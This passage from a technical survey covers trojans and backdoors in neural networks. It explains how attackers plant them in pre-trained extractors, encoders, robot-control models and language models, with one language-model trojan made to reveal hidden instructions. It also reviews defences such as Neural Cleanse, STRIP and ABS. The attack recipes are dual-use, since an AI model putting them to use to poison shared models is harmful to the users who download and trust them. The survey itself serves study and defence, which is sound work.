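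Attackers have used this in practice. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 and nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets. Some of the code stole login details or collected information about the computer, and some opened a "reverse shell", a connection that lets an outsider send commands to the computer. The study counted only what its detection system caught, so the true number may be higher.

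The most direct remedy is a file format that cannot contain instructions, such as SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. It stores only the values of the weights, so loading a file involves very few kinds of operation, and independent security audits have supported its safety. People can still hide data in those values, but SafeTensors removes one way of getting the data to run.

The move away from pickle files has been slow. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. Many of these also offered a SafeTensors version, but repositories with only pickle models were downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

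PyTorch also has a restricted loader that accepts pickle files but permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some libraries turn off the restriction so their models will load, which leaves users dependent on scanners.

Scanners usually work from a list of forbidden functions, so they miss unlisted dangerous functions. They can also miss a forbidden function that the file calls indirectly. Kellas and colleagues made a test model for each of these weaknesses, and both got past two leading scanners. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a harmless language model with more than a million downloads, and the team had to read the code of the model and its library to confirm it was safe.

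PickleBall analyses the library that produced a model to work out which functions the model's files legitimately need, and blocks all others. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Because about one harmless model in five won't load, users may be tempted to turn the protection off, as some libraries already do with PyTorch's loader. An attacker might also find a way to do damage using only the permitted functions, though this would be harder.

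Safer formats and scanners deal only with code that runs during loading. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they cannot show what the weights will make an AI agent do once it is running.

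## Can a trojan survive when the victim keeps only the feature extractor?

A safe file format preserves an attacker's changes to a network's weights, but many users keep only the feature extractor and train a new classifier. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that 2,220 of 16,167 machine learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular pre-trained networks.

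A trojan normally ties its trigger to one of the network's outputs, but a victim who keeps only the feature extractor deletes all the outputs. The attacker also has to plant the trojan before knowing which classes the victim will use. In the tests on Swedish signs in *BadNets* and on gender in the NDSS 2018 paper, the trigger still caused mistakes after the victim replaced the classifier, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave. Three teams soon looked for ways to restore that control.

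### A patch made from a picture

*Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that lets the attacker make new triggers after the victim has finished training. (Yu Ji, who led this work, is not the Yujie Ji who led the GitHub study.) The attacker picks a picture of whatever they want the network to report, and a second network, the generator, turns it into a small patch. When the patch appears on another photograph, the trojaned extractor should produce the features of the attacker's picture. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the victim's animal recogniser to mistake a water ouzel, a small bird, for a guinea pig, so they run a photograph of a guinea pig through the generator and put the resulting patch on the photograph of the bird.

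Let F be the original extractor, F′ the trojaned one and C′ the victim's future classifier. X is an ordinary photograph, X′ is the attacker's picture, and X_T is X with the patch made from X′. The attacker wants

C′(F′(X)) = C′(F(X))

C′(F′(X_T)) = C′(F(X′))

The first equation keeps the network's behaviour normal on clean pictures. The second makes the network respond to the patched photograph as it would to the attacker's picture.

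The attacker has neither C′ nor the victim's pictures. Yu Ji and colleagues therefore used the original ImageNet classifier, C, and ImageNet's own pictures as substitutes. They reasoned that features trained this way work well for many later tasks, so a trojan trained this way should too. Training minimises

(1 − α) L[C(F′(X)), Y] + α L[C(F′(X_T)), Y′]

where L measures the error, Y is the correct label for X, and Y′ is the label of the attacker's picture. The program draws X and X′ independently, so the generator has to work for any combination of the two.

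The generator's encoder, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, turns the attacker's picture into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns that list into a patch. The program then stamps the patch in a random place on the photograph, which should make the trojan less sensitive to position than the NDSS trigger.

Training updates the extractor F′, the decoder and a new last layer on the encoder. The rest of the encoder and the classifier C stay frozen. Freezing C forces the trojan into the layers the victim will keep.

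The weight α starts at 0.001, so an error on an ordinary picture counts 999 times as much as an error on a patched one. The generator learns only from the second term, and such a small α would almost stop its learning, so the program raises the generator's learning rate to compensate. Once clean accuracy and attack success have settled, the attacker lowers α to 0.0001, or 0.0005 for MobileNet-V2, and trains further. For VGG16 this happened after 12 passes through the data. Training with the larger α establishes the trojan but lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and training with the smaller one recovers much of that accuracy.

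### One trojan, 1,000 possible answers

Yu Ji and colleagues first tested the networks with their original classifiers, using randomly chosen photographs and target pictures from ImageNet:

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Loss | Attack success rate | Target among the top five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.37% | 72.38% | 0.99 points | 50.27% | 75.87% |
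| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 73.88% | 2.27 points | 37.55% | 65.34% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.81% | 69.32% | 2.49 points | 31.04% | 57.64% |

The MobileNet-V2 figures here come from the paper's table; its text gives slightly worse ones. A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the attacker does control the answer, but only about half the time at best. Earlier trojans had success rates much closer to 100%, but most had only one target class.

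The paper explains VGG16's better results by its size, which leaves more redundant weights for a trojan to use. This doesn't fit the design very well. VGG16 has about 138 million weights, but most of them are in the fully connected layers at the end, which stay frozen during the attack. Its convolutional layers have only about 15 million, fewer than ResNet50's 23 million. If redundancy is the reason, it must mean something other than the number of weights the attacker can change.

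Yu Ji and colleagues also argue that attack success cannot, in theory, exceed the network's recognition accuracy, because the trigger will fail if the network cannot recognise the target picture. By this standard, 50.27% is a good result for a network that is right 72.38% of the time. The argument would hold if training enforced the second equation above, which requires the trojaned network to give the same output that the original network gave for the target picture. But the loss they minimised rewards the picture's correct label, Y′, whether or not the target network would have recognised the picture.

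The encoder receives the target picture, and the target network receives only the patch. If VGG16 misclassifies a certain guinea pig as a hamster but the ResNet50 encoder classifies it correctly, the generator can still produce the patch that VGG16 has learned to classify as "guinea pig". The encoder's own accuracy is more of a limit, but the attacker can get around it by choosing a clear picture, or by making patches from 20 pictures and keeping the one that works best on a private copy of the network. The reported rates are averages over random pictures, so a careful attacker should do better.

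### Five kinds of flower

To test transfer, Yu Ji and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the trojaned VGG16 and trained a new classifier to recognise five kinds of flower. Accuracy on clean photographs was 91.56%, against 91.70% with an untouched extractor, a difference no user would notice. When the photographs carried a patch, the trojaned network predicted the attacker's chosen flower 38.15% of the time. The clean network predicted that flower for 3.14% of patched photographs and classified 87.24% of them correctly.

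The comparison shows that the trojan causes nearly all of the errors, but not how well the attacker controls them. The test excluded cases where the photograph and the target picture showed the same flower, so each photograph had four possible wrong answers. A patch that only scrambled the features, leaving the network to guess, would hit the chosen flower about 20% of the time. One that always pushed the answer to a random wrong flower would hit it 25% of the time. The measured rate of 38.15% shows that the attacker has some control, but much less than a comparison with 3.14% suggests. The paper does not report how often the trojaned network still named the correct flower, which would have helped to separate causing errors from controlling them.

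This matters more for the next test, in which the victim fine-tuned the convolutional layers along with the new classifier. High learning rates for those layers removed the trojan but also reduced accuracy on clean pictures. At low rates, attack success stayed between 20% and 40%. At 0.001, the rate that gave the best accuracy, it was between about 17% and 29%. The paper concludes that the attack remains effective, since a victim would naturally choose the most accurate version. But a patch could also reach 17% to 29% by confusing the network without steering it toward a chosen output. The trojan still disrupted the network, but it's unclear whether it was still programmable.

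Fine-tuning every layer also raised clean accuracy to 95.24%, nearly 4 points more than training the classifier alone. Users therefore have a good reason to fine-tune the whole network even if they don't know about trojans.

### Similar histograms

Yu Ji and colleagues also claim that the trojan is hard to detect. They plotted histograms of the weights in each layer of the clean and trojaned VGG16 and found almost no difference. Histograms of the activations on patched pictures matched less closely but had nearly the same mean and variance. They concluded that statistical methods such as activation clustering and fine-pruning could not detect the trojan, but they did not report running either one.

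A histogram shows how often each value occurs but not where. Shuffling all the weights within a layer would leave the histogram unchanged, but the network would stop working. A detector can look at which neurons are active together, or compare patched pictures with ordinary pictures that receive the same label, but the histograms do not contain that information. They do rule out a crude trojan with a few enormous weights.

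The attack's wider reach also requires more data and computation than most others from this period. The attacker needs ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled pictures, and has to train the whole extractor and a generator together over many passes. The NDSS attacker needed no original training data and no graphics processor, and PoTrojan needed no training. But the attacker has to do this training only once. Each new target then takes a single picture and one run of the generator, and the same published extractor can end up in many victims' products.

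The flower test is the only evidence for the broader claim that one trojan can affect applications in different fields. The flower images are ordinary colour photographs, like those in ImageNet. The team did not test medical scans or satellite images, which the extractor's features fit less well.

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes a generator that takes a class label and produces a faint trigger for it, and presents this as the first method that can make a model assign any input to any class. The programmable trojan had already done this for 1,000 classes three years earlier, though much less reliably. Using a label is also more restrictive than using a picture, because the attacker can only target classes that existed when the generator was trained.

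### One chosen input

Yujie Ji and colleagues designed their attack to target one particular input instead of using a general trigger, so that it would need almost no data. The attacker wants the finished system to put that input, such as a scan of a particular patient's skin, in a target class. The attacker has the input and one example of the target class, but no other data from the victim's field, and does not know what classifier the victim will add or how the victim will tune the system.

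The program begins by making noisy copies of both inputs, adding noise only to the parts that matter least for recognising them. It runs the copies through the extractor and looks for features that stay large and steady despite the noise. If μ is the average value of a feature over the copies and σ is its spread, the feature's score is

s = μ/σ

Features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, are probably the ones that a classifier will rely on.

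For each weight in one layer, the program then calculates how far a change would move the trigger input's features away from its own class and towards the wanted one. It also calculates how much the change would disturb the example of the wanted class, which serves as a rough guide to the harm done to all other inputs. With the settings used in most tests, the program changes a weight only if it is in the top 5% of its layer for usefulness and the bottom 5% for harm. It repeats this process until the trigger's features stop changing.

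They tried this on three classifiers and then fine-tuned every layer on the victim's data:

| System | Attack success rate | Difference in clean accuracy on the victim's task |
|---|---|---|
| Skin disease from photographs, three classes | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Spoken digits | 96% | 0.6 points |
| Faces of 500 people | 97% | 0.3 points |

The attack's success rate on skin photographs fell to about 96% after 400 passes of fine-tuning and then held steady. With other designs for the new classifier, it ranged from 80% to 99%. The attacker could plant ten triggers in one extractor, and all ten worked in 90% of attempts. In a steering system with three cameras, the trojan raised the squared error on the trigger scene to 0.22, compared with an average of 0.018 for the clean system.

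Changing a middle layer worked best, for much the same reason as in the NDSS attack. Changes near the input had to be large to affect the features, which damaged accuracy, and fine-tuning easily undid changes near the output.

These success rates are much higher than the programmable trojan's, but the task is easier because the extractor only has to memorise one input. In the experiments, the trigger came from the victim's own held-out data, and the attacker had the exact file that the system would later receive. Yujie Ji and colleagues also tested noisy copies, which worked in nearly every case, but they counted only copies of triggers that had already succeeded. A new picture of the same patient in different light would be a harder test than a noisy copy of the same photograph. Like PoTrojan, the attack therefore suits stored or uploaded files better than a live camera.

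### A class the published model does not have

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, again used a patch that works on any picture, but they fixed the target class in advance and chose one that the published network does not contain. They presented the attack at the CCS security conference under the title *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*.

Suppose the company with the face recogniser at its front door plans to build it from a public network that recognises celebrities. Alice works there and is not a celebrity. An attacker who can find photographs of her prepares the public network as follows:

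1. Replace the last layer and retrain the network on pictures of Alice and of other people, so that its features suit the task.
2. Choose an internal layer K and compute a patch that gives any face features similar to Alice's at that layer.
3. Adjust the weights to make the match closer.
4. Put the original last layer back, which removes Alice from the list of possible answers.
5. Publish the network, with the advice to freeze at least the first K layers when retraining it.

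In the third step the program minimises

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(F_K(x̃), φ)

where ℓ is the ordinary training error, x̃ is the picture with the patch, F_K gives the features at layer K, and φ is the average of Alice's features there. D measures the squared difference, and λ sets how much the match counts.

The backdoor is incomplete at this stage because the network has no output class for Alice. The company completes it by training a new last layer on photographs of Alice. That layer learns to associate certain features with Alice, and the patch produces the same features. A scan of the published network's classes cannot find the target, and the company's own training data are clean.

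Yao and colleagues used a patch that covered 4% of the picture, and tested the attack with 3 to 50 pictures of the target class and then with only one:

| Task | Success with several pictures | Success with one picture | Clean accuracy, trojaned source (several pictures) | Clean accuracy, clean source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
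| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

They describe clean accuracy as comparable to an honest network's. This is true of three tasks, but the face recogniser lost 5.6 points, which a company that had tried another source network would probably notice. They also measured only the victim's finished network. For the iris test, the attacker retrained a face network on pictures of irises and put the old face classifier back on top, so a user who first checked how well the published network still recognised celebrities might have found a problem.

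The attack also needs few pictures of other people. In the face test, four pictures of each of 31 people gave 100% success, and two of each gave 93.1%. The patch has to be computed, since each of 100 random patterns tried on traffic signs succeeded less than 20% of the time.

In further tests, the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the victim's. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone photographs of real stop signs, 90.8% with irises cropped from portraits found online, and 99.8% with web pictures of politicians. The attacker could also prepare for several possible targets, such as the likely candidates for president. Success stayed close to 100% for up to three politicians and fell to 60% for nine. These tests show that the attacker can succeed with poor pictures of the target. The trigger seems to have been a digital square in the corner of the picture,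 so the tests provide little evidence about printed stickers.

### What if the victim retrains everything?

The latent backdoor depends on the victim following the attacker's advice about which layers to freeze. When Yao and colleagues planted it in the 14th of 16 layers and the victim retrained any earlier layer, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. They saw a drawback to this defence, because a user with few pictures will overfit if every layer can change. In their face test, clean accuracy fell as more layers were retrained.

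The other two papers suggest that many users would retrain all the layers anyway. Doing so made the network more accurate on the flower task. In the speech system, training only the classifier left accuracy about 12 points lower than tuning the whole system, and Yujie Ji and colleagues dismissed that approach as impractical. A user with enough data to retrain every layer will often remove a latent backdoor unintentionally.

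| | Programmable trojan | Model-reuse attack | Latent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Patch generated from any picture | One chosen input | Computed patch |
| When the attacker picks the answer | After the victim's training | Before release | Before release |
| Data from outside the model | ImageNet | The trigger and one example of the wanted class | 1 to 50 pictures of the wanted class, plus similar pictures of others |
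| Success when the early layers stay frozen | 38.2% | 100% (speech only) | 96.6% to 100% |
| Success when every layer changes | About 17% to 29% | 96% to 98% | 0% (faces only) |

The percentages come from different networks, tasks and learning rates, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. In 2019 an attacker could have a trigger that worked on any picture, a free choice of target after release, or reliable survival through full fine-tuning, but no design offered all three.

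### Later attacks on pre-trained encoders

Large feature extractors, now usually called encoders, increasingly learn from unlabelled pictures or from pictures with captions. OpenAI trained CLIP, a well-known example, on more than 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with first showing that poisoned data can plant a backdoor in encoders that learn by contrasting examples. Another attack, BadEncoder, altered the encoder's weights directly. It worked well when the victim kept the encoder unchanged, but fine-tuning was still a problem for the attack.

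*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a plausible reason why a backdoor gradually fades during fine-tuning. If the trigger is a white square in the corner, it never appears in the victim's clean pictures, so nothing in fine-tuning maintains its link to the target class. The paper's attack, TransTroj, uses a trigger that already resembles the target class in the encoder's features. If the target is "sunflower", every real sunflower in the victim's data then helps preserve the backdoor.

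The attacker downloads ten pictures of sunflowers and averages their features to get a reference point r. The attacker then computes a faint pattern t, spread over the whole picture, that brings any picture's features as close as possible to r without changing any colour value by more than 10 out of 255. Finally, the attacker retrains the encoder to pull the features of pictures containing t even closer to r while keeping those of clean pictures where they were. This used 50,000 unlabelled pictures, though 10,000 worked nearly as well.

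Hao Wang and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks for 20 passes on six tasks, starting from three different encoders. TransTroj succeeded between 91.5% and 100% of the time, while BadEncoder succeeded less than 10% of the time in 13 of the 18 combinations. One encoder could also carry five triggers, each for a different task, and every trigger worked at least 98% of the time. Some of this success probably doesn't depend on the altered weights, because the attacker computes the trigger to resemble the target class in a clean encoder. The victim's task must also include the target class, so the attacker has to guess one of the task's classes correctly.

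Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, retested latent backdoors and three other attacks under full fine-tuning. They retrained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target. The latent backdoor succeeded 2.3% of the time, which confirms the weakness its inventors had found. The best of the other older attacks reached 22.4%.

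Their own attack reached 87.1%. The attacker collects pictures similar to the victim's, fine-tunes several copies of the network on them to imitate the victim's fine-tuning, and computes a trigger that works on all the copies. The attacker then trains the encoder on the victim's kind of task and on the trigger at the same time, so both rely on the same features. Removing the trojan would then damage features that the victim needs. A last round of training suppresses the trigger's effect. The trigger worked on 0.01% of pictures in the published encoder, and the victim's clean fine-tuning restored its effect. As with TransTroj, part of the success may come from the trigger alone, since the attacker designs it to fool fine-tuned networks.

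Qixuan Jin and colleagues also report a stricter success rate, which counts a picture only if it belongs to a class other than the target and the trigger changes the network's answer to the target. In a two-class test on tissue samples, with "no tumour" as the target, the latent backdoor scored 57.0% by the usual measure and 1.9% by the strict one. Nearly all of its successes by the usual measure were pictures that the network would have called "no tumour" without the trigger. Jin and colleagues' own attack reached 87.5% on ResNet-50, 48.9% on CLIP and 39.7% on DINOv2, another large encoder, by the strict measure when the attacker's and victim's aerial photographs came from different collections.

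The attack depends heavily on the attacker guessing the victim's task. When the attacker prepared it on photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the strict success rate fell from 45.2% to 0.04%, although both tasks use the same ten labels. A detector designed for CLIP also flagged all five trojaned CLIP models, and its repair method cut the attack's success rate to 2.2%.

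Some developers still freeze the encoder, which makes the attack much easier. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, note that LLaVA and MiniGPT, which answer questions about pictures, were trained with their vision encoders frozen. Their attack makes a triggered picture produce nearly the same features as a picture the attacker chose, so the language model fluently describes the chosen picture and answers follow-up questions about it. They report a success rate above 99%. The programmable trojan similarly aims to make the network treat one picture as another, but here the attacker fixes the second picture in advance.

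*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reuses the latent backdoor's idea of hiding where the victim makes no changes, this time in models that control robots. The attacker measures which parts of the model barely change during ordinary fine-tuning and plants the backdoor only there, rather than advising the victim to freeze certain layers. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded 95.3% and 91.7% of the time on two simulated benchmarks and 79.8% of the time on real robots. An earlier attack, BadVLA, succeeded between 31.7% and 39.4% of the time in the same tests.

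Results for language models are mixed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trojan that reacts to the length of the input and makes the model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the trojan still worked about 40% of the time, and accuracy on the new task was almost the same as for a clean model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that its trojan persisted 99% to 100% of the time through further training on programming and mathematics problems, but that training used methods meant to preserve the model's earlier skills. When the user updated the whole model without these methods, the trojan's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the model's original task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, fell to 81%.

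## Could defenders detect or remove these trojans?

Users who retrain a whole network sometimes remove a trojan without knowing it was there. From 2018 onwards, researchers designed defences to remove trojans deliberately, or at least to warn the user about them. Which defence a user can apply depends mostly on whether they have the training data, the finished network, or only the inputs that arrive once the network is in use.

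### Pruning idle neurons

*BadNets* found neurons that are active when the trigger is present and almost inactive otherwise. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used this finding to design a defence for a customer who has outsourced the training but kept some clean images. The customer runs these images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount.

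Pruning first removes neurons that do nothing for any input. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, which weakens the attack while accuracy on clean inputs holds. In three test networks, the attack's success rate dropped sharply only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. When the loss of accuracy was limited to 4%, pruning reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces with sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

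A trojan can also use the same neurons as ordinary recognition. When Kang Liu and colleagues built such a trojan, pruning cut the face recogniser's accuracy on clean pictures to below 23% before the trojan stopped working. They therefore fine-tuned the network on clean pictures after pruning it. Fine-tuning alone often fails because it barely changes neurons that clean pictures don't activate. Pruning removes those neurons, and fine-tuning can then change the ones the trojan shares with ordinary recognition.

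| Trojaned network | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning only | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces, trojan in shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, trojan in shared neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, trojan in shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

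Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 points, and fine-tuning took only minutes on powerful graphics processors. The traffic sign figures look worse partly because that attack had no target class, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

*Fine-Pruning* presents its speech test as a replication of the NDSS 2018 attack, but used a quite different method. The team trained the network on 3,000 clean recordings and 300 poisoned ones. The trigger made the network report the digit after the one spoken, instead of always giving the same answer. The good result for speech is therefore evidence about data poisoning, not about a trigger computed from an already trained network.

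### Checking the training pictures

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned pictures. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed comparing the activations that training pictures produce. A poisoned network can label a picture "Alice" because of her face or because of the trigger, and the two kinds of picture should produce different activations late in the network. The defender takes all the pictures with one label, sorts their activations into two clusters, and looks for a suspicious split, such as one cluster that is much smaller than the other. In the 2017 sunglasses attack, perfectly separating the poisoned pictures from the clean ones would typically produce one cluster an eighth the size of the other.

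Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each picture a score instead:

score(x) = ((f(x) − μ) · v)²

Here f(x) is the picture's list of features, μ is the average of f(x) over all pictures with the same label, and v is the direction in which those pictures differ most from one another. If the poisoned pictures form a distinct group, v tends to point towards that group, and the poisoned pictures receive the highest scores. The defender discards the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the network.

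Both methods need the training set, which someone who downloads a finished network rarely has. They also assume that poisoned pictures produce unusual features inside the network. An attack called Adversarial Backdoor Embedding violates this assumption by training the network to give triggered and clean pictures features that a second network cannot tell apart.

### Blending each input with others

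STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, works while the network is in use. It blends each incoming picture with a series of clean ones and measures how uncertain the network is about each blend. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. Suppose the front-door camera sees Bob, and STRIP blends his photograph with one of Carol. If the network gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If Bob is wearing the stamp and it survives the blending, the network might give Alice 0.99 and divide the rest among the other nine employees, which makes the entropy only about 0.11 bits. A low average over many blends is the warning sign.

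STRIP doesn't require the training data or access to the weights. But it can detect a trojan only once the network is running, and only if the trigger is strong enough to dominate a blended image.

### The smallest mask for each class

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues try to detect a trojan before the buyer installs the network. They assume the buyer has the network and some correctly labelled pictures, but no example of the trigger. They reason that a trojan creates a shortcut to its target class. An attacker would have to cover much of each photograph to make a clean network label everyone "Bob", but a small stamp is enough to make a network with a trojan for Alice label everyone "Alice".

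The program therefore searches for the smallest change that sends all pictures to a given class. It combines a picture x with a pattern of colours Δ according to a mask m:

x′ = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

Each mask value lies between 0, which leaves the pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it. For each class t, gradient descent adjusts both m and Δ to minimise

Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The first sum runs over the clean pictures and is large when the network doesn't assign them to class t. The second adds up the mask values, so it measures the mask's size. The program adjusts λ as it runs to keep more than 99% of the pictures in class t. In the NDSS attack, the attacker also computed a pattern by gradient descent but fixed the mask in advance.

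Suppose the program finds these mask sizes for the ten employees: 12 for Alice, and 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90, 95 and 101 for the others. The median is 82. Alice's mask is 70 away from it, and the others are between 2 and 19 away. The median of all ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, and gets 11.9. Dividing each distance by 11.9 gives the anomaly index:

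Alice: 70 ÷ 11.9 = 5.9

Next smallest mask: 12 ÷ 11.9 = 1.0

The program flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2, so it flags only Alice. Medians work well here because one extreme value hardly changes them. Alice's mask would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation, leaving her only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks: four that they had poisoned as in *BadNets* and the two face networks released by the NDSS team. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. However, in a poisoned face recogniser with 1,283 names, the program also flagged 23 names that the attack had not targeted. In a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 values would fall more than two standard deviations below the average by chance, so a threshold of 2 is rather low for a network with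 so many classes. Even so, the program flagged no names in the clean version of that network.

The search finds both the trojan and its target label. The NDSS team had suggested looking for a label that appears unusually often among a network's mistakes, but this consistently failed when Wang and colleagues tried it on their trojaned traffic sign network.

Large triggers are harder to detect because their masks no longer stand out for being small. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the method failed on square triggers more than 14 pixels wide. Attacks with several target classes are also harder to detect, because small masks become normal. Among 43 kinds of sign, detection became very difficult once more than eight had their own triggers. The search still reconstructed those triggers correctly, so a cautious user could retrain the network against every trigger it reconstructed without knowing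 which were real. When every class had a trigger, this retraining reduced the attacks' average success rate to 2.83%.

A trigger that works only on inputs from one class takes longer to find, because the program has to check each pair of source and target classes. This multiplies the computation by the number of classes unless the user finds a shortcut.

### How Neural Cleanse did against the NDSS trojans

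Neural Cleanse detected the NDSS trojans but did not recover their triggers. The original stamps covered 3,481 and 3,598 pixels, while the reconstructed masks had sizes of 311 and 574 and appeared elsewhere in the picture. For the poisoned networks, the reconstruction was usually close to the real trigger. Wang and colleagues think the NDSS method also affects neurons other than the one it targets, so a wider range of patterns can set off the trojan.

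This made removal more difficult. Pruning the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed trigger cut that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A filter that monitored the same neurons at run time missed 4.3% of triggered pictures in one NDSS network and 28.5% in the other, with false alarms on 5% of clean pictures. For the poisoned networks, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered pictures.

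Retraining worked much better. The program stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of a set of clean pictures, kept their correct labels, and trained the network for one pass over the whole set. The attack's success rate with the real triggers fell from 99.9% to 3.7% for the square and from 97.6% to 0% for the watermark. Accuracy on clean pictures rose to about 79%, slightly above the network's accuracy before the attack.

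Retraining on clean pictures alone worked nearly as well against the NDSS trojans, cutting the attacks' success rates to 10.9% and 0%. It hardly helped on the four poisoned networks, where the triggers still worked more than 93% of the time. A trojan added by retraining a few layers therefore seems much easier to remove than one learned during the original training.

But the retraining set was a tenth of the original training data, or about 262,000 faces. Someone who downloads a face recogniser because they have few pictures of their own can't easily repeat this. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full scan of such a network could also take up to 17 days, compared with the 3.6 days the attacker needed on a laptop. To save time, they ranked all the classes after a short search and finished the calculation only for the most suspicious ones and a random sample. On the network with 1,283 names,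 this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Five of the seven people who designed the NDSS attack later worked on a detector for it. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, draws on the old medical practice of stimulating parts of a brain with an electric current and observing the effects. It runs a clean picture through the network and varies one neuron while holding the others in the same layer at their normal values. If the neuron is part of a trojan, some range of values should sharply raise the score of a single class.

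For each class, the program records how far the neuron can raise that class's score above its normal level. It repeats this with pictures of other classes and keeps the smallest increase, because a trojan neuron should raise the score whatever the picture shows. It then ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest increases across classes, because a neuron that detects an ordinary feature, such as wings, may raise the scores of several classes at once.

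A high rank is only grounds for suspicion. For each of the top ten neurons, the program searches for a small pattern that strongly activates the neuron but has little effect on its neighbours, then tests the pattern on pictures it didn't use in the search. If the pattern makes the network assign nearly all of these pictures to one class, that suggests a trojan. One picture per class is enough, far fewer than Neural Cleanse normally uses.

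Yingqi Liu and colleagues tested 177 trojaned networks and 144 clean ones. The reconstructed triggers worked on 77% to 100% of test pictures in the trojaned networks. In the clean networks, the best pattern worked on up to 80% of pictures, but always on a smaller share than in the trojaned networks for the same task. For three NDSS networks, two for faces and one for age, the rate was 100%, compared with 10% and 38% for their clean counterparts. Scanning a face network took about five hours.

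Yingqi Liu and colleagues report that ABS detected 98% to 100% of poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 60% to 73% for Neural Cleanse. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the Neural Cleanse rate is how often it flagged the right class, while the ABS rate is the average success of its reconstructed triggers. They also found that Neural Cleanse missed every trigger covering more than 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas its inventors had detected triggers covering up to 18% of an image of a handwritten digit.

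The 80% score in clean networks came from a shortcut that the network had learned without anyone planting it. Some of the reconstructed patterns looked like antlers and made the network classify pictures as deer, because most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers. The same ambiguity arose when the team scanned 30 networks from a public collection. In one age recogniser, a small pattern made the network place 88% of test pictures in the 25 to 32 age range, far above the other age recognisers' scores. The team called it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", since the scan can't distinguish a planted trigger from a shortcut learned in ordinary training.

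ABS assumes that a single neuron can reveal the trojan and that the trigger works on pictures of any class. It might therefore miss a trojan that needs several neurons to act together. In tests of three ways to spread the behaviour over more neurons, ABS still detected the trojans when it examined 40 candidates instead of ten.

### Which attacks did the tests cover?

| Defence | Networks its inventors tested | Networks from the NDSS team | Attacks with results from Pang and colleagues |
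|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Three trained on poisoned data | None | All eight |
| Activation clustering | Trained on poisoned data | None | None |
| Spectral signatures | Trained on poisoned data | None | None |
| STRIP | Trained on poisoned data | None | All eight |
| Neural Cleanse | Four trained on poisoned data, two from the NDSS team | Two for faces | All eight |
| ABS | 170 trained on poisoned data, seven from other teams | Two for faces, one for age | Seven |

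Most of these tests used data poisoning attacks, probably because they are easy to reproduce. None covered PoTrojan, SIN2 or the programmable trojan, so the claims that those attacks are hard to detect rest mainly on their inventors' own evidence, such as the weight histograms for the programmable trojan.
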